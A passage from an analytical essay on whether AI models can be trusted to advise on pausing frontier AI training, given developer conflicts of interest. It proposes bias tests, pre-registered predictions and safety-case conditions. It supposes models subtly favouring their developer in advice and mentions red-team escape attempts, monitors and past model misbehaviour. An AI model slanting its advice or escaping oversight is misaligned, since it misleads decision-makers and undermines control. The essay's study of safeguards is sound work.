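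It isn't always obvious which recommendation would benefit the developer. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, though investors may have had other reasons to buy. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation that serves its own interests. An evaluator who looked for bias only in advice against pausing could miss a model that favours its developer by recommending a pause.

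### Should anyone rely on such advice?

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for the research group Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) urge developers to speed up the development of AI tools that help people forecast, coordinate and manage the largest risks. Their best argument is that if AI progress leaves only a short period for decisions like OpenAI's, good tools that arrive a few months earlier could improve many decisions they would otherwise come too late to affect.

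One objection is that early tools could also spread bad advice early. This objection is weaker for tools whose output people can check, such as a program that finds gaps in monitoring, than for a system that recommends a national policy on pauses in AI development.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, explains why that difference matters. *Alignment research* is the search for ways to make AI systems behave as people intend. Experiments can expose mistakes in some of this work, but conceptual work, such as an argument about how a far more capable system would behave, lacks that feedback. Experts may disagree about whether such an argument is good. Much strategic advice is also conceptual.

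Carlsmith doesn't conclude that automation is hopeless, and people sometimes recognise a good argument they couldn't have produced. A recommendation to pause also includes testable claims, such as how many training runs lack monitoring or how long repairs will take. Evaluators can check those, then argue about the rest. But an accurate estimate of repair time doesn't show that the adviser is right about distant dangers.

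Others consider the conflict of interest decisive. A developer chooses its model's training data, rewards the answers it prefers, and controls what outsiders learn about its security. A slight bias in the model's advice could then reach every government that consults it. Outsiders also cannot rely on the developer's tests alone. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not predict misbehaviour as severe as this summer's.

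Human experts have conflicts of interest too, since many work for developers or hold their shares, so excluding AI advisers wouldn't make the remaining advice neutral. Models are also much easier to test for bias than people, because a researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times with the names changed. But being easy to test doesn't make an untested model trustworthy. Until such tests exist, it is safer to use a developer's model to find facts and objections than to let it decide whether its developer should pause.

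### Safeguards and what they would detect

Asking models from different developers for advice can reveal a preference peculiar to one company, but it can't reveal a belief that the developers share, such as that somebody will build very powerful AI soon whatever anyone decides. The evaluator should therefore also consult human advisers with no ties to the industry.

Hiding or swapping the developer's name, as in the test above, shows whether the name itself affects the advice. A model could probably recognise the Hugging Face incident without the name, just as it could recognise the Cuban missile crisis, so the evaluator should use invented incidents that could plausibly have happened at either company.

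Predictions recorded beforehand can show that an adviser misjudged the danger or later changed its story. Before a pause, the adviser could state the probability that a red team will find a new way out within two weeks, that the monitors will catch a planted violation, and that repairs will take more than a month. All three predictions can be checked even if no disaster happens.

If a developer stated its conditions for reversing the decision to delay, outsiders could tell whether it lowered the standard once delay became expensive. In August OpenAI said it would gather more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run, but didn't say how much would be enough. When it reported the restart, it said new safety and security requirements were in place, but outsiders had no published threshold to compare with the results. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied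 with its safety progress by January, but that statement doesn't specify how much progress would be enough either.

OpenAI has since proposed a partial remedy in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before any such run at the most advanced level continues. A useful document would set conditions for training, for example that it resumes only if an outside team fails to escape in 500 attempts, and stops again after any unauthorised connection to the internet. An AI adviser could help draft these conditions, but someone who gains nothing from resuming should decide whether the developer has met them.
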